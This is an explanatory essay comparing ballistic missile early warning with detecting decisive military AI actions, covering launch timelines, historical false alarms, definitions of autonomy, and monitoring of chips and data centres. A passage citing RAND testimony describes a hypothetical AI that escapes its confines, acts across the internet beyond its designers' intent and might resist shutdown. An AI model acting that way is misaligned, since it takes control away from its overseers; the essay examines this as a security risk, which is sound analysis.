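# Early Warning of Decisive Military AI Actions, and the Comparison with Missile Launch Detection

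## How missile launch detection works and why states want an equivalent for AI

Early warning of decisive military AI actions means recognising that an adversary has started a consequential AI-driven operation while there is still time to respond. Such an operation might be a cyberattack that software plans and carries out on its own, a mass drone attack, or a strike on nuclear forces that AI has helped to locate. The obvious comparison is with the detection of ballistic missile launches. A ballistic missile burns its rocket motor for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts to its target along an arc. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and satellites detect the heat of its launch within about a minute. The government under attack therefore has most of the flight to check the report and choose a response.

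Whether a similar system exists or could exist for AI depends on why missile launch detection works. It works partly because of physics and partly because of procedure, and it has occasionally failed in both respects.

### From the launch to the president's decision

American government scientists were studying ways to track missiles by their heat as early as 1948, according to *Space-Based Early Warning* (Richelson, 2013), but radar came into service first. By the early 1960s, a chain of ground radars called the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System gave the United States about 15 minutes' notice of an attack. The infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program then extended this to 25 to 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents.

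The satellites detect the exhaust plume, the column of hot gas behind a burning rocket motor. Air University's *AU Space Primer* (2003), a US Air Force textbook, describes how the Defense Support Program satellites tracked missiles by the plume's infrared radiation. Their successors, the Space-Based Infrared System, image the Earth's whole surface every ten seconds, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*. Rocket motors differ in fuel and design, so their exhaust gases differ in composition and temperature. The Star's *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024) explains that analysts can quickly identify a missile from these differences.

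Radar takes over once the missile's motor burns out, because there is no longer a plume for satellites to follow. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command rulebook, which later rules may have replaced. The rulebook places the main warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain. Computers combine the satellite and radar data to work out where the missile came from, how high it will climb and roughly where it will land. Two satellites that view the same plume from different angles give its position in three dimensions, and the rulebook grades regional coverage as fully working only where such a double view exists.

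Radar extends the track and also provides a separate check on the satellites. It bounces radio waves off the missile, whereas the satellites detect heat, so whatever deceives one kind of sensor is unlikely to deceive the other. The American military requires two different sources of information to confirm an incoming missile before it retaliates, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom (2026) judge in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China, which has built both kinds of sensor, probably lacks this rule.

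The 2011 rulebook splits warning into three jobs. Detection picks out a launch from background noise such as solar glare or the aurora. Discrimination uses factors such as direction and location to separate launches that threaten the United States or its allies from those that do not. Notification sends the result to command centres. Discrimination is the hardest to automate because, as Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, deciding whether a launch is a threat takes knowledge of the political and military situation as well as sensor data.

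Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, estimated the timing of the whole sequence for a Russian attack on the United States. The table follows Blair (2019), *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, which is an expert's reconstruction, not an official schedule.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plume and send the data to command centres |
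| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
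| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives an order, the Pentagon transmits it, and launch crews authenticate it |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |

### Usable warning time

The half-hour flight overstates how much time a government has. A better measure is usable warning time: the time from the start of an attack to irreversible harm, less the time that goes on detecting, checking and deciding. On Blair's figures detection takes 1 minute, checking and briefing another 9, and the president's deliberation 7, with radar confirmation arriving during the deliberation. If the first warheads land at minute 27, the sum is

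27 − (1 + 9 + 7) = 10 minutes,

and if they land at minute 30 it is 13. Sending the order and emptying the silos takes ten minutes by itself. The slack in the best-understood warning system in the world is therefore somewhere between nothing and three minutes.

When missile flights are shorter, leaders can have less time than they need to decide. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon mistakenly told Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the US national security adviser, that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. Odom said afterwards that the call had made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Postol (2022) estimates that Russian leaders would have 7 to 8 minutes' radar warning of American submarine-launched missiles. Blair's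 American procedure takes 16 minutes from detection to decision. If Russian leaders followed it, they would reach a decision 8 or 9 minutes after the warheads landed, even if every sensor worked perfectly.

Commanders require less proof for a warning when a missile's flight time is short. Under the 2011 rulebook, warning of an attack on North America must be unambiguous. For missiles fired within a region, which arrive sooner, the policy is "assured" warning, which means operators report as fast as they can and accept more false reports. This trade-off between speed and certainty matters for any form of attack faster than a missile.

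The value of the minutes of warning depends on what a state would lose by letting them run out, which some terms from nuclear strategy help explain. A first strike is a nuclear attack on an opponent that has not yet used its own nuclear weapons, usually to destroy them. A second strike is the retaliation a state can still deliver after suffering a first strike. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* treats the ability to deliver a second strike as the basis of deterrence. Launch on warning is the policy of retaliating based on sensor data, before any nuclear weapon has landed. Strategic stability means that neither side sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis.

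The case for launch on warning is that a surprise attack could destroy land-based missiles in their silos. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, argues that the United States would lose little by waiting, because about 1,050 of the some 1,500 warheads available for retaliation at the time were on submarines, which an attacker could not find. If that is right, and as long as the submarines stay hidden, launching within the ten minutes would save less than a third of the force, and a president who distrusts a warning could wait and still have most of it.

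### Five properties that make it work

The mechanism rests on five properties, and together they make a test that can be put to any other kind of attack.

1. A conspicuous signature. A signature is a physical or digital trace that reliably accompanies an activity. A long-range missile cannot get off the ground without burning its motor, and it does so for 4 to 7 minutes in plain view of the satellites. The attacker has no quiet way of doing the same thing.

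2. A definite starting moment. Ignition divides a missile that threatens from a missile that is on its way. Every entry in Blair's table counts from that instant, and nobody has to argue about when the attack began.

3. A close link between the sign and a hostile act. Very little besides a rocket looks like a rocket launch. Tests and space launches do, but states announce many of these beforehand, and numbers and trajectories separate most of the rest: one missile heading for a test range is not two hundred heading for North America.

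4. A known origin. By combining sensors the US government can work out the launch point within seconds or minutes, as Time's *What If Hawaii's False Missile Alert Had Been Real?* describes. If the point is a silo field, it also identifies the owner. A patch of ocean is less informative.

5. Time left before impact. Detection must leave a positive remainder once checking and deciding are done.

Some nuclear weapons also lack one or more of these properties. Cruise missiles and bombers, which fly through the air under continuous power, give off only weak infrared signatures compared with the heavy plume of a ballistic missile, as Richter and Tom note. Blair expects that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection for their entire flight. These weapons lack the first property and therefore the last. A ballistic missile from a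 nearby submarine has a detectable plume and a clear start, but it leaves too little warning time. Long-range ballistic missiles have all the properties and little else does, so an AI action that lacked one or two would resemble weapons that nuclear states already live with.

### Where the system has gone wrong

The 2011 rulebook states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". The historical cases are useful for showing where in the chain the error arose and what corrected it. How likely a false alarm is under given conditions is a separate, more mathematical question.

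On 9 November 1979, computers produced a false warning of a full-scale Soviet strike. It appeared on screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, at the Pentagon, and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Many accounts, including Wright's, blame a technician who loaded a training tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. It says that software simulating an attack to test the computers inexplicably passed into the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

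Sensor data ended the scare. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data failed to confirm any missiles within six minutes, and Wright adds that the radar sites were reporting nothing either. Relations with Moscow were also fairly calm, so officers doubted the warning from the start. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

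The following June, a faulty 46-cent computer chip replaced zeros with 2s in routine messages about the number of missiles launched. According to Kimball (2019), an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, on the night of 3 June 1980 to report that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. The sensors again showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was worse, because this time the sensor itself was wrong. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker near Moscow that checked reports from a new satellite warning system. The system reported one American missile launch, then more, up to a total of five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the likely cause from the geometry. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana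 lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor with a brightness that resembled a missile plume. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's low viewing angle to keep out natural background light.

Petrov reported the alarm as false. His reasoning, according to Forden and colleagues, was that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. Chatham House, the London policy institute, also cites the lack of supporting radar data and the computer's rating of the warning at the highest level of reliability, which Petrov thought technically impossible under the conditions. Readings from other satellites in the same system matched the alarm, so checking it against the same kind of sensor did not help. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. The year after the incident, the Soviet Union apparently set aside a satellite in a different orbit to watch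 the same missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a real launch but misidentified it. Norwegian and American scientists had sent up a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. To the operators it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine, possibly a single shot meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had sent a letter a month earlier with the launch site, the expected impact areas and a window of dates, but it never reached the operators. A few more minutes of tracking did most to correct the error, by showing that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Russian satellites were also still monitoring the American missile fields, and according to the Nuclear Museum, President Boris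 Yeltsin could probably see that no full-scale attack was under way.

Analysts disagree about how dangerous this was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares their accounts. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age because, in his account, Yeltsin opened the briefcase that relays nuclear orders. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Podvig's account seems better founded because it draws on conversations with people who knew the system, and because Russian procedure does not provide for a launch in response to a single missile. But both accounts accept that the radar operators misread the launch, and this happened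 in a period of unusually good relations.

Independent evidence mattered in all these cases, and so did having a few minutes to check it. If an attack left no second, physically different trace, an officer in Petrov's position would have only the first warning and would have to guess whether it was real.

### How the question reached AI

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 28 February 2019, the journalist Thomas Friedman asked Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, whether AI needed the kind of regulation that nuclear weapons had received. According to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), Kissinger replied that arms control had been a "theory of numbers", which meant reducing how many weapons each country had. He said this required transparency, which would be very hard to establish for AI, and concluded that "the other side's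 ignorance is one of your best weapons".

Four years later, Kissinger returned to the point with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). They argue that nuclear weapons could be counted because they were physical objects, and that restraint emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. AI, by contrast, develops in people's minds and in laboratories, they argue, and "its deployment is difficult to observe". They do not examine any attempt to observe an AI deployment, so the claim is well informed but still needs testing.

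It also covers only half of the problem. Counting missiles gives capability warning, which is notice that an adversary has, or will soon have, the means for a decisive action. Detecting a missile's plume gives attack warning, which is notice that a particular attack is being prepared or has begun. Kissinger and Allison write about capability warning. A state might notice an attack from its early effects without knowing what AI systems its rival has, or it might know the location of every large data centre and still miss the attack.

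Kissinger's remark about ignorance applies to both because it concerns motive. Kissinger and Allison recall that during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance of their territory, to reduce the risk of mistakes. Each side accepted surveillance in exchange for being able to monitor the other. That bargain loses its appeal if a government comes to believe that its advantage in AI will last only while its rival remains ignorant.

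States need warning of AI actions because of what AI might do to the forces that a second strike depends on. Much current writing on AI and nuclear warning, including Agahi's, instead covers the use of AI to sort sensor data inside warning systems. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that to disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to get round launch on warning, find and destroy the submarines, and find and destroy any mobile launchers, all at the same time. The last two are largely problems of search. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects that AI able to locate submarines and mobile launchers reliably would undermine a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate, and so increase the incentive to strike first. Wright's case for waiting out a doubtful warning would also fail, since it depends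 on submarines that nobody can find. Working out the position of the last hidden submarine on a computer produces no plume for satellites to detect, so the victim may have no warning until missiles are already on their way to it.

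## What counts as a decisive autonomous action, and when it begins

Suppose a state uses AI to find an enemy's submarines and fires missiles at them a month later. One could date the attack from the search, the order to fire or the launch. Usable warning time runs from the start of an attack, so the victim had a month if the attack began with the search, but only minutes if it began with the launch. A missile launch begins at ignition, but somebody has to choose the starting point of an AI action, and the choice depends on the type of action.

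### What the terms cover

"AI" is the loosest of the terms. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys the military systems that go by that name. Some propose targets. Israel's Gospel system picks out buildings and infrastructure to bomb, and Israel says that a person must approve every strike. Others steer weapons. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. The US Air Force has a program that predicts when aircraft will need maintenance, and the Pentagon has another that searches its own policy documents. The paper concludes that a criticism of one system often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean.

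They are mainly concerned with ethics and law, but the point also holds for detection. Radar may pick up a drone as it flies to its target, but a list of targets is just a file on a server, and maintenance software gives no sign of an attack at all. A workable definition of a military AI action is an operation against another state's forces or vital systems in which AI does work that people could not have done at the same speed or scale. A raid on thousands of targets that software found overnight would qualify, but an air raid would not qualify merely because software scheduled the bombers' repairs.

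Diplomats have argued over the meaning of "autonomous" for more than a decade. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, describes these systems as combinations of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a newsletter that follows the talks. Adding "identify" narrows the class because, read strictly, it excludes a weapon that chooses among targets a person has already identified. A weapon still meets the definition if people specify a category of target and the machine picks the objects within it, according to an explanation in a UN transcript. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, called the group's definition essential and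 urged states not to weaken it. States have not yet made it law. A review conference in November 2026 ended with an agreement to continue work for two more years, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The UN wording covers only weapons, which is too narrow for a warning system that must also look for hostile software. Here, an autonomous action is one whose steps a machine selects and carries out without a human approving each one, though a person may have set the goal. The action need not involve AI. A News points out that some autonomous weapons contain none, while many military drones leave every decision to a pilot.

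Autonomy is hard to see from outside. A drone with one of the Ukrainian modules looks the same whether a pilot is controlling it or it has become autonomous because jamming has started. Once it is autonomous, the defender can no longer intercept messages between pilot and drone or take advantage of pauses while someone decides what to do.

A decisive action is one that, if it succeeds, leaves the victim unable to reverse the outcome or to retaliate effectively. Whether an action is decisive depends on the victim as much as on the weapon. The political scientist James Fearon observes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To be decisive against North Korea,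 an action would have to prevent those forces from retaliating effectively. Against a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, seizing territory it could not win back might be enough.

Whether an action is decisive also depends on how long its effects last. Fearon argues that a cyberattack on a nuclear state's command and communications would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike or overthrow the government. The cyberattack is therefore not decisive by itself, but it can be the first step in a decisive action.

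### Six possible starting points

An AI action has up to six moments that could count as its beginning. The warning times in the table are rough estimates based on how such actions work, and nobody has measured them.

| Moment | What a detector would have to observe | Warning before serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is built | Research, computing power, specialist staff, trials | Months to years, though an attack may never come |
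| It is placed in position | Hostile software in the victim's own networks, or weapons moved within range | Hours to years |
| Authority is delegated to it | A changed rule or setting inside the rival's command system | Anything from seconds to years |
| It is ordered or triggered | A message, or the event that the system has been waiting for | Less than a second to hours |
| It takes its first step | Drones leaving the ground, or a program starting to spread | Seconds to hours |
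| It has its first effect | Damage or failures in the victim's systems | None, unless worse harm is still to come |

Missiles pass through the same moments. The United States built its missiles and put them in silos decades ago, and a president's order would come before any launch. A foreign government can know that an attack is under way without observing any of this, because the launch itself is so conspicuous. The first step of an AI action may go unnoticed, in which case the defender has to look earlier or later in the sequence.

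Looking for earlier signs adds uncertainty about what the rival has built. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that a state could define reliable indicators of a rival's approach to a tipping point in AI. There may be no clear line between having a capability and lacking it, and a working model in a laboratory is some way from a working military unit. Fearon stresses that even a brilliant design for drone swarms has to pass through factories, production lines and many small decisions before an army can use it. Physical weapons can therefore be observed for a long period during their development. Software needs no factory, so the gap between a capable program and a usable one could be far shorter.

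Delegation is probably the hardest moment to observe, since nothing physical has to move. A government could give a system standing permission to act under certain conditions by changing a line in its instructions, and leave it in place for years. The closest nuclear parallel is a leader authorising commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital.

Detecting an attack at its first effect can sometimes leave time to respond. A nuclear missile's first effect comes too late for this. But if an attacker starts by cutting the victim's communications and still has to send missiles afterwards, the communications failure is a warning. It could leave roughly the missiles' flight time in which to respond, though the victim would have to try to do so without working communications.

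A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the choice of starting point. An attacker plants a program in a military network 180 days before using it, and once triggered the program takes 5 minutes to do irreversible harm. The victim needs 17 minutes for detection, checking and decision, as in Blair's reconstruction of the American procedure. Counted from the trigger, usable warning time is

5 − 17 = −12 minutes.

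The warning time counted from the planting is 180 days less those 12 minutes, if somebody finds the program on the day it arrives. If they find it on day 179, about a day is left. A claim that AI attacks leave no warning time, or plenty, means little unless its author specifies when the warning time starts.

### Capability warning and attack warning

Evidence that a rival has built or positioned a system is capability warning. Evidence of an order, a trigger, a first step or a first effect is attack warning. Evidence of delegation falls between the two, because it means an attack could now start without any further human decision but does not show that one is coming.

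A government that learns of a new capability can disconnect vital systems from outside networks, disperse its forces or build decoys, and it has time to argue about the cost. If it learns of an attack, it has to choose among the defences it already has. Mistaking a new capability for an attack is dangerous because the government may then treat a procurement problem as a reason for preemption, which means attacking first in the belief that the other side is about to attack.

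Lonergan similarly distinguishes deterring the development of a military AI capability from deterring its use, and thinks deterring particular uses is more feasible. A threat has to refer to something both sides can recognise, and "Do not disable our early-warning satellites" meets that standard better than "do not build a superintelligence". A warning system also needs a defined event to look for, but the event that is easiest to define may leave the least time to respond.

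### Four hard cases

Software planted months before use is the clearest test of the distinction. Planting it puts a capability in position, so finding it gives capability warning, though the intruder may only ever use the access to spy. If the program can trigger itself, say on a set date or when it detects that a war has begun, then placement, delegation and order happen together, and there will be no later message to intercept. A defender who finds such a program can treat it as an attack already under way. But a defender may not know the program is there, and has to take it apart to learn how it is triggered. Fearon notes that when a military system fails, its owner may be unable to tell an enemy intrusion from an ordinary fault.

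A strike that AI plans and people fly is a military AI action but not an autonomous one. Radar can track the aircraft as it would in any other raid, so attack warning works as usual. But AI leaves less time to detect preparations, because staff officers who might have spent weeks choosing targets, and been overheard doing so, may now need only an afternoon. Human approval can also be cursory. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system presents its recommendations may lead people to accept them without enough scrutiny. If an officer approves a hundred targets in an hour, it may be unclear whether the officer or the AI chose them. This hardly matters for early warning, since the aircraft look the same either way.

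An action that the system's own government never intended is harder to classify. In testimony to the US Senate titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) of the American research organisation RAND treats an extreme version as a national security problem in its own right. He describes a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its confines and acts across the internet in ways its designers did not intend. It might also resist being switched off. In less extreme cases, which involve no escape, a drone could attack the wrong ship, or a program ordered to penetrate one network could spread into another that controls nuclear forces.

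In such cases, nobody orders the action. The government delegated some authority to the system, but not the authority to do this. A spy in its defence ministry would correctly report that nobody was planning an attack. Only the later moments in the sequence are visible, and the victim may see them before the system's owner does. The definition of a decisive action cannot include intent, because harm is just as irreversible if nobody meant it. Intent is part of attribution, which means establishing who carried out an action and whether they meant to. An officer who sees drones crossing a border can recognise the action within minutes without knowing whether a human decided on it.

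The last case is a series of small actions that are decisive only together. Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, any one of which could destroy an attacker's cities. The attacker's software finds the submarines one by one and tracks them. The victim can retaliate until the software finds the tenth, although that search looks exactly like the others. The definition has to apply to the whole campaign, so the inception is in principle the first search, but no one could have recognised it as such at the time. A defender would need to know how many submarines the attacker had already found, which is among the most closely guarded secrets a state can have.

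Mitre describes a related case, "systemic shifts", in which armed forces adopt AI widely and alter basic balances, such as the one between hiding and finding. Such a shift has no single plan and no definite start date, so it can produce capability warning at most. Information campaigns may be similar. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical "phantasmal war" that would break up a society's shared sense of reality and do more damage than bombs. If such a war is possible, it would consist of a great many messages, none of which would be an attack by itself.

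### Could any AI action be decisive?

Much of the concern about early warning comes from one argument, which Mitre developed with a RAND colleague, Joel Predd. It concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of mental tasks. AGI might, they argue, suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Their example is a "splendid first cyber strike", a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot answer in kind. They present this as a possibility to plan for. For it to come true, four things would have to hold:

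1. The capability arrives suddenly. Mitre asks what the US government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million elite programmers.
2. The system finds and exploits weaknesses in enemy networks faster than defenders can repair them.
3. The attack takes away the victim's means of retaliation.
4. The attacker has a lead over its rivals, and uses it before they catch up.

The claim about finding weaknesses has grown stronger since 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons why past cyber operations have seldom had broad and lasting effects: attackers could not confidently predict their operations' effects, had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and had too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help most with the shortage of experts. Predicting effects may remain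 harder, which would matter greatly to an attacker with only one chance to disarm a nuclear power.

The argument is weakest on retaliation. In Mitre's example, the strike disables a retaliatory *cyber*strike. A nuclear power that had lost its ability to hack would still have its missiles, so the strike would not be decisive unless it also disabled the nuclear forces. Fearon, replying to Mitre and Predd, doubts that AGI could do this with any confidence. He argues that an attacker would have to destroy bombers and hidden stores of weapons along with submarines and mobile launchers, and that thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work in an operation nobody could rehearse. The defender could meanwhile multiply decoys, move forces at random, or even keep missile submarines in a large lake where no enemy ship could hunt them. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial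 General Intelligence*, agrees that AGI is most likely to outperform people in cyberspace, but thinks fighting better there is far from leaving an enemy defenceless, partly because AGI would have no reliable way into systems with no outside connection. Access to such systems is sometimes possible, since the Stuxnet program reached Iranian centrifuges in a plant cut off from the internet.

It is also unclear whether a lead would last. RAND sets out two views. One is that rivals invest and imitate, so an early advantage wears away, as it has with other technologies. The other is that AI could allow a leader to entrench its position permanently. Mitre supplies evidence for the first view, noting that in military history adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. This gives some reason to doubt the idea of a wonder weapon.

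Lonergan, who teaches international affairs at Columbia University, considers the politics of the question. The essay responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose that great powers deter one another's bids for dominant AI by threatening sabotage, but its reasoning also applies to Mitre and Predd. Lonergan argues that deterrence works only if the adversary understands a threat, believes it and trusts that compliance will be met with restraint. A technical advantage guarantees none of these conditions and may undermine some of them. A fast autonomous weapon can make a threat more believable because nothing will hold it back, but this can also make a promise of restraint less believable. Secrecy also makes deterrence harder, because a state cannot easily display an AI capability without giving some of it away. Lonergan concludes that AI will have no uniform effect on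 deterrence.

Lonergan's argument is persuasive about how states will bargain, but it doesn't answer part of the wonder-weapon argument. A strike that destroyed every means of retaliation would work whatever the victim had believed beforehand. Whether such a strike is feasible depends on sensors, networks and submarines, and Fearon gives the better reply on that question. Lonergan's argument applies to the decision to attack or prepare for attack, which leaders base on what they think they know. The two sides are closer on that point than they seem, since Mitre told the Senate that perceptions of a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology itself.

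Policy exercises provide a little evidence for this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI conferred a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on how much time was left depended on how they defined AGI. Participants in a simulation do not carry a president's responsibility. Still, they disagreed about when the period for responding had begun, and their advice differed accordingly.

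### What the need for early detection rests on

The case for early detection requires that some AI action could do irreversible harm, or that leaders believe it could, but it does not require AGI or a wonder weapon that works. Fearon's argument suggests that a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power is unlikely. It is less reassuring for other states, or in disputes over territory that a nuclear power would not risk its cities to defend. Fearon accepts that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A government that wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail may still want to strike first, and detection could then help show that no decisive action has begun.

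Warning must also let the victim do something it otherwise could not, and this is the premise most open to challenge. Wright's argument about missiles applies here too: if hidden forces would survive any attack, attack warning is worth fairly little to a nuclear state. Capability warning would be worth more, because the forces survive only if their owner stays ahead of efforts to find them. Fearon's countermeasures all take time to put in place, so even the argument that AI cannot disarm a nuclear power depends on that power learning early enough what its rivals can do.

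## Signs of preparation: data centres, people, secrecy and defensive moves

Long before any attack, a state can watch its rivals build up their AI. Advanced systems run on specialised chips, housed in large buildings that draw electricity and give off heat. Firms order equipment and hire specialists, and researchers publish their work or stop publishing it. These signs can give capability warning at most. A foreign analyst can learn a good deal about where a rival's computers are, but much less about what they are doing.

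### Counting the chips

Chip purchases are among the earliest signs, and analysts find them in public tenders, company filings and sales records. Bloomberg used such documents to identify plans for 39 Chinese data centres, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The plans called for 115,000 Nvidia chips that American export rules restrict, 80,500 of them at one site in Xinjiang. xAI trained its Grok 3 model on about 100,000 similar chips, so the Xinjiang plan was of a similar scale. But analysts could not tell from the documents whether the chips would get past the export rules, or what the owners would run on them.

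Investigators can also add up records for the whole world, because few firms make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming an owner, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could be no larger than that, but a million chips would still equip ten clusters like Grok 3's.

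An observer may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had traced only about 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking just for the largest sites.

### Finding the buildings

The largest data centres are very hard to miss. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, needs more land than 450 football pitches, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of building, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI relies mainly on satellite images, building permits and company statements. A rival that wants secrecy will not publish permits, so a foreign analyst would have to rely more on the images.

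Heat can show when a finished data centre starts operating. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can often detect this days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat.

Cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this clue weakens as sites get smaller. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

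| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much less reliably |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | No |

A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd. The 10 MW detection limit comes from one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software for finding data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better.

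Electricity use is a second clue, because a data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use far less at night. Analysts need the power company's records to see this pattern, and a foreign state will rarely have them unless it steals them. Even with the records, analysts could mistake a Bitcoin mine for a data centre, because its pattern is much the same. A government could also avoid leaving such records by generating the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce at least that much.

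They also note that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. If that continued for five and a half years, the power needed for the same amount of computing would fall to

130 ÷ 1.6^5.5 ≈ 9.8 MW,

which is just below the size at which Clymer's software stopped finding sites. Better algorithms reduce the computing that a given capability requires, so the real margin is shorter. Satellite monitoring of data centres works now largely because frontier AI is still so wasteful of power.

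Deliberate hiding makes all these estimates worse. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers increasingly spread training over many smaller clusters, none of which needs to look unusual.

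Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, asked whether a state could secretly train a frontier model on the seabed, using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. A Chinese company already runs computers in sealed capsules on the seabed off Hainan, cooled by seawater. Teague and colleagues found that power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand.

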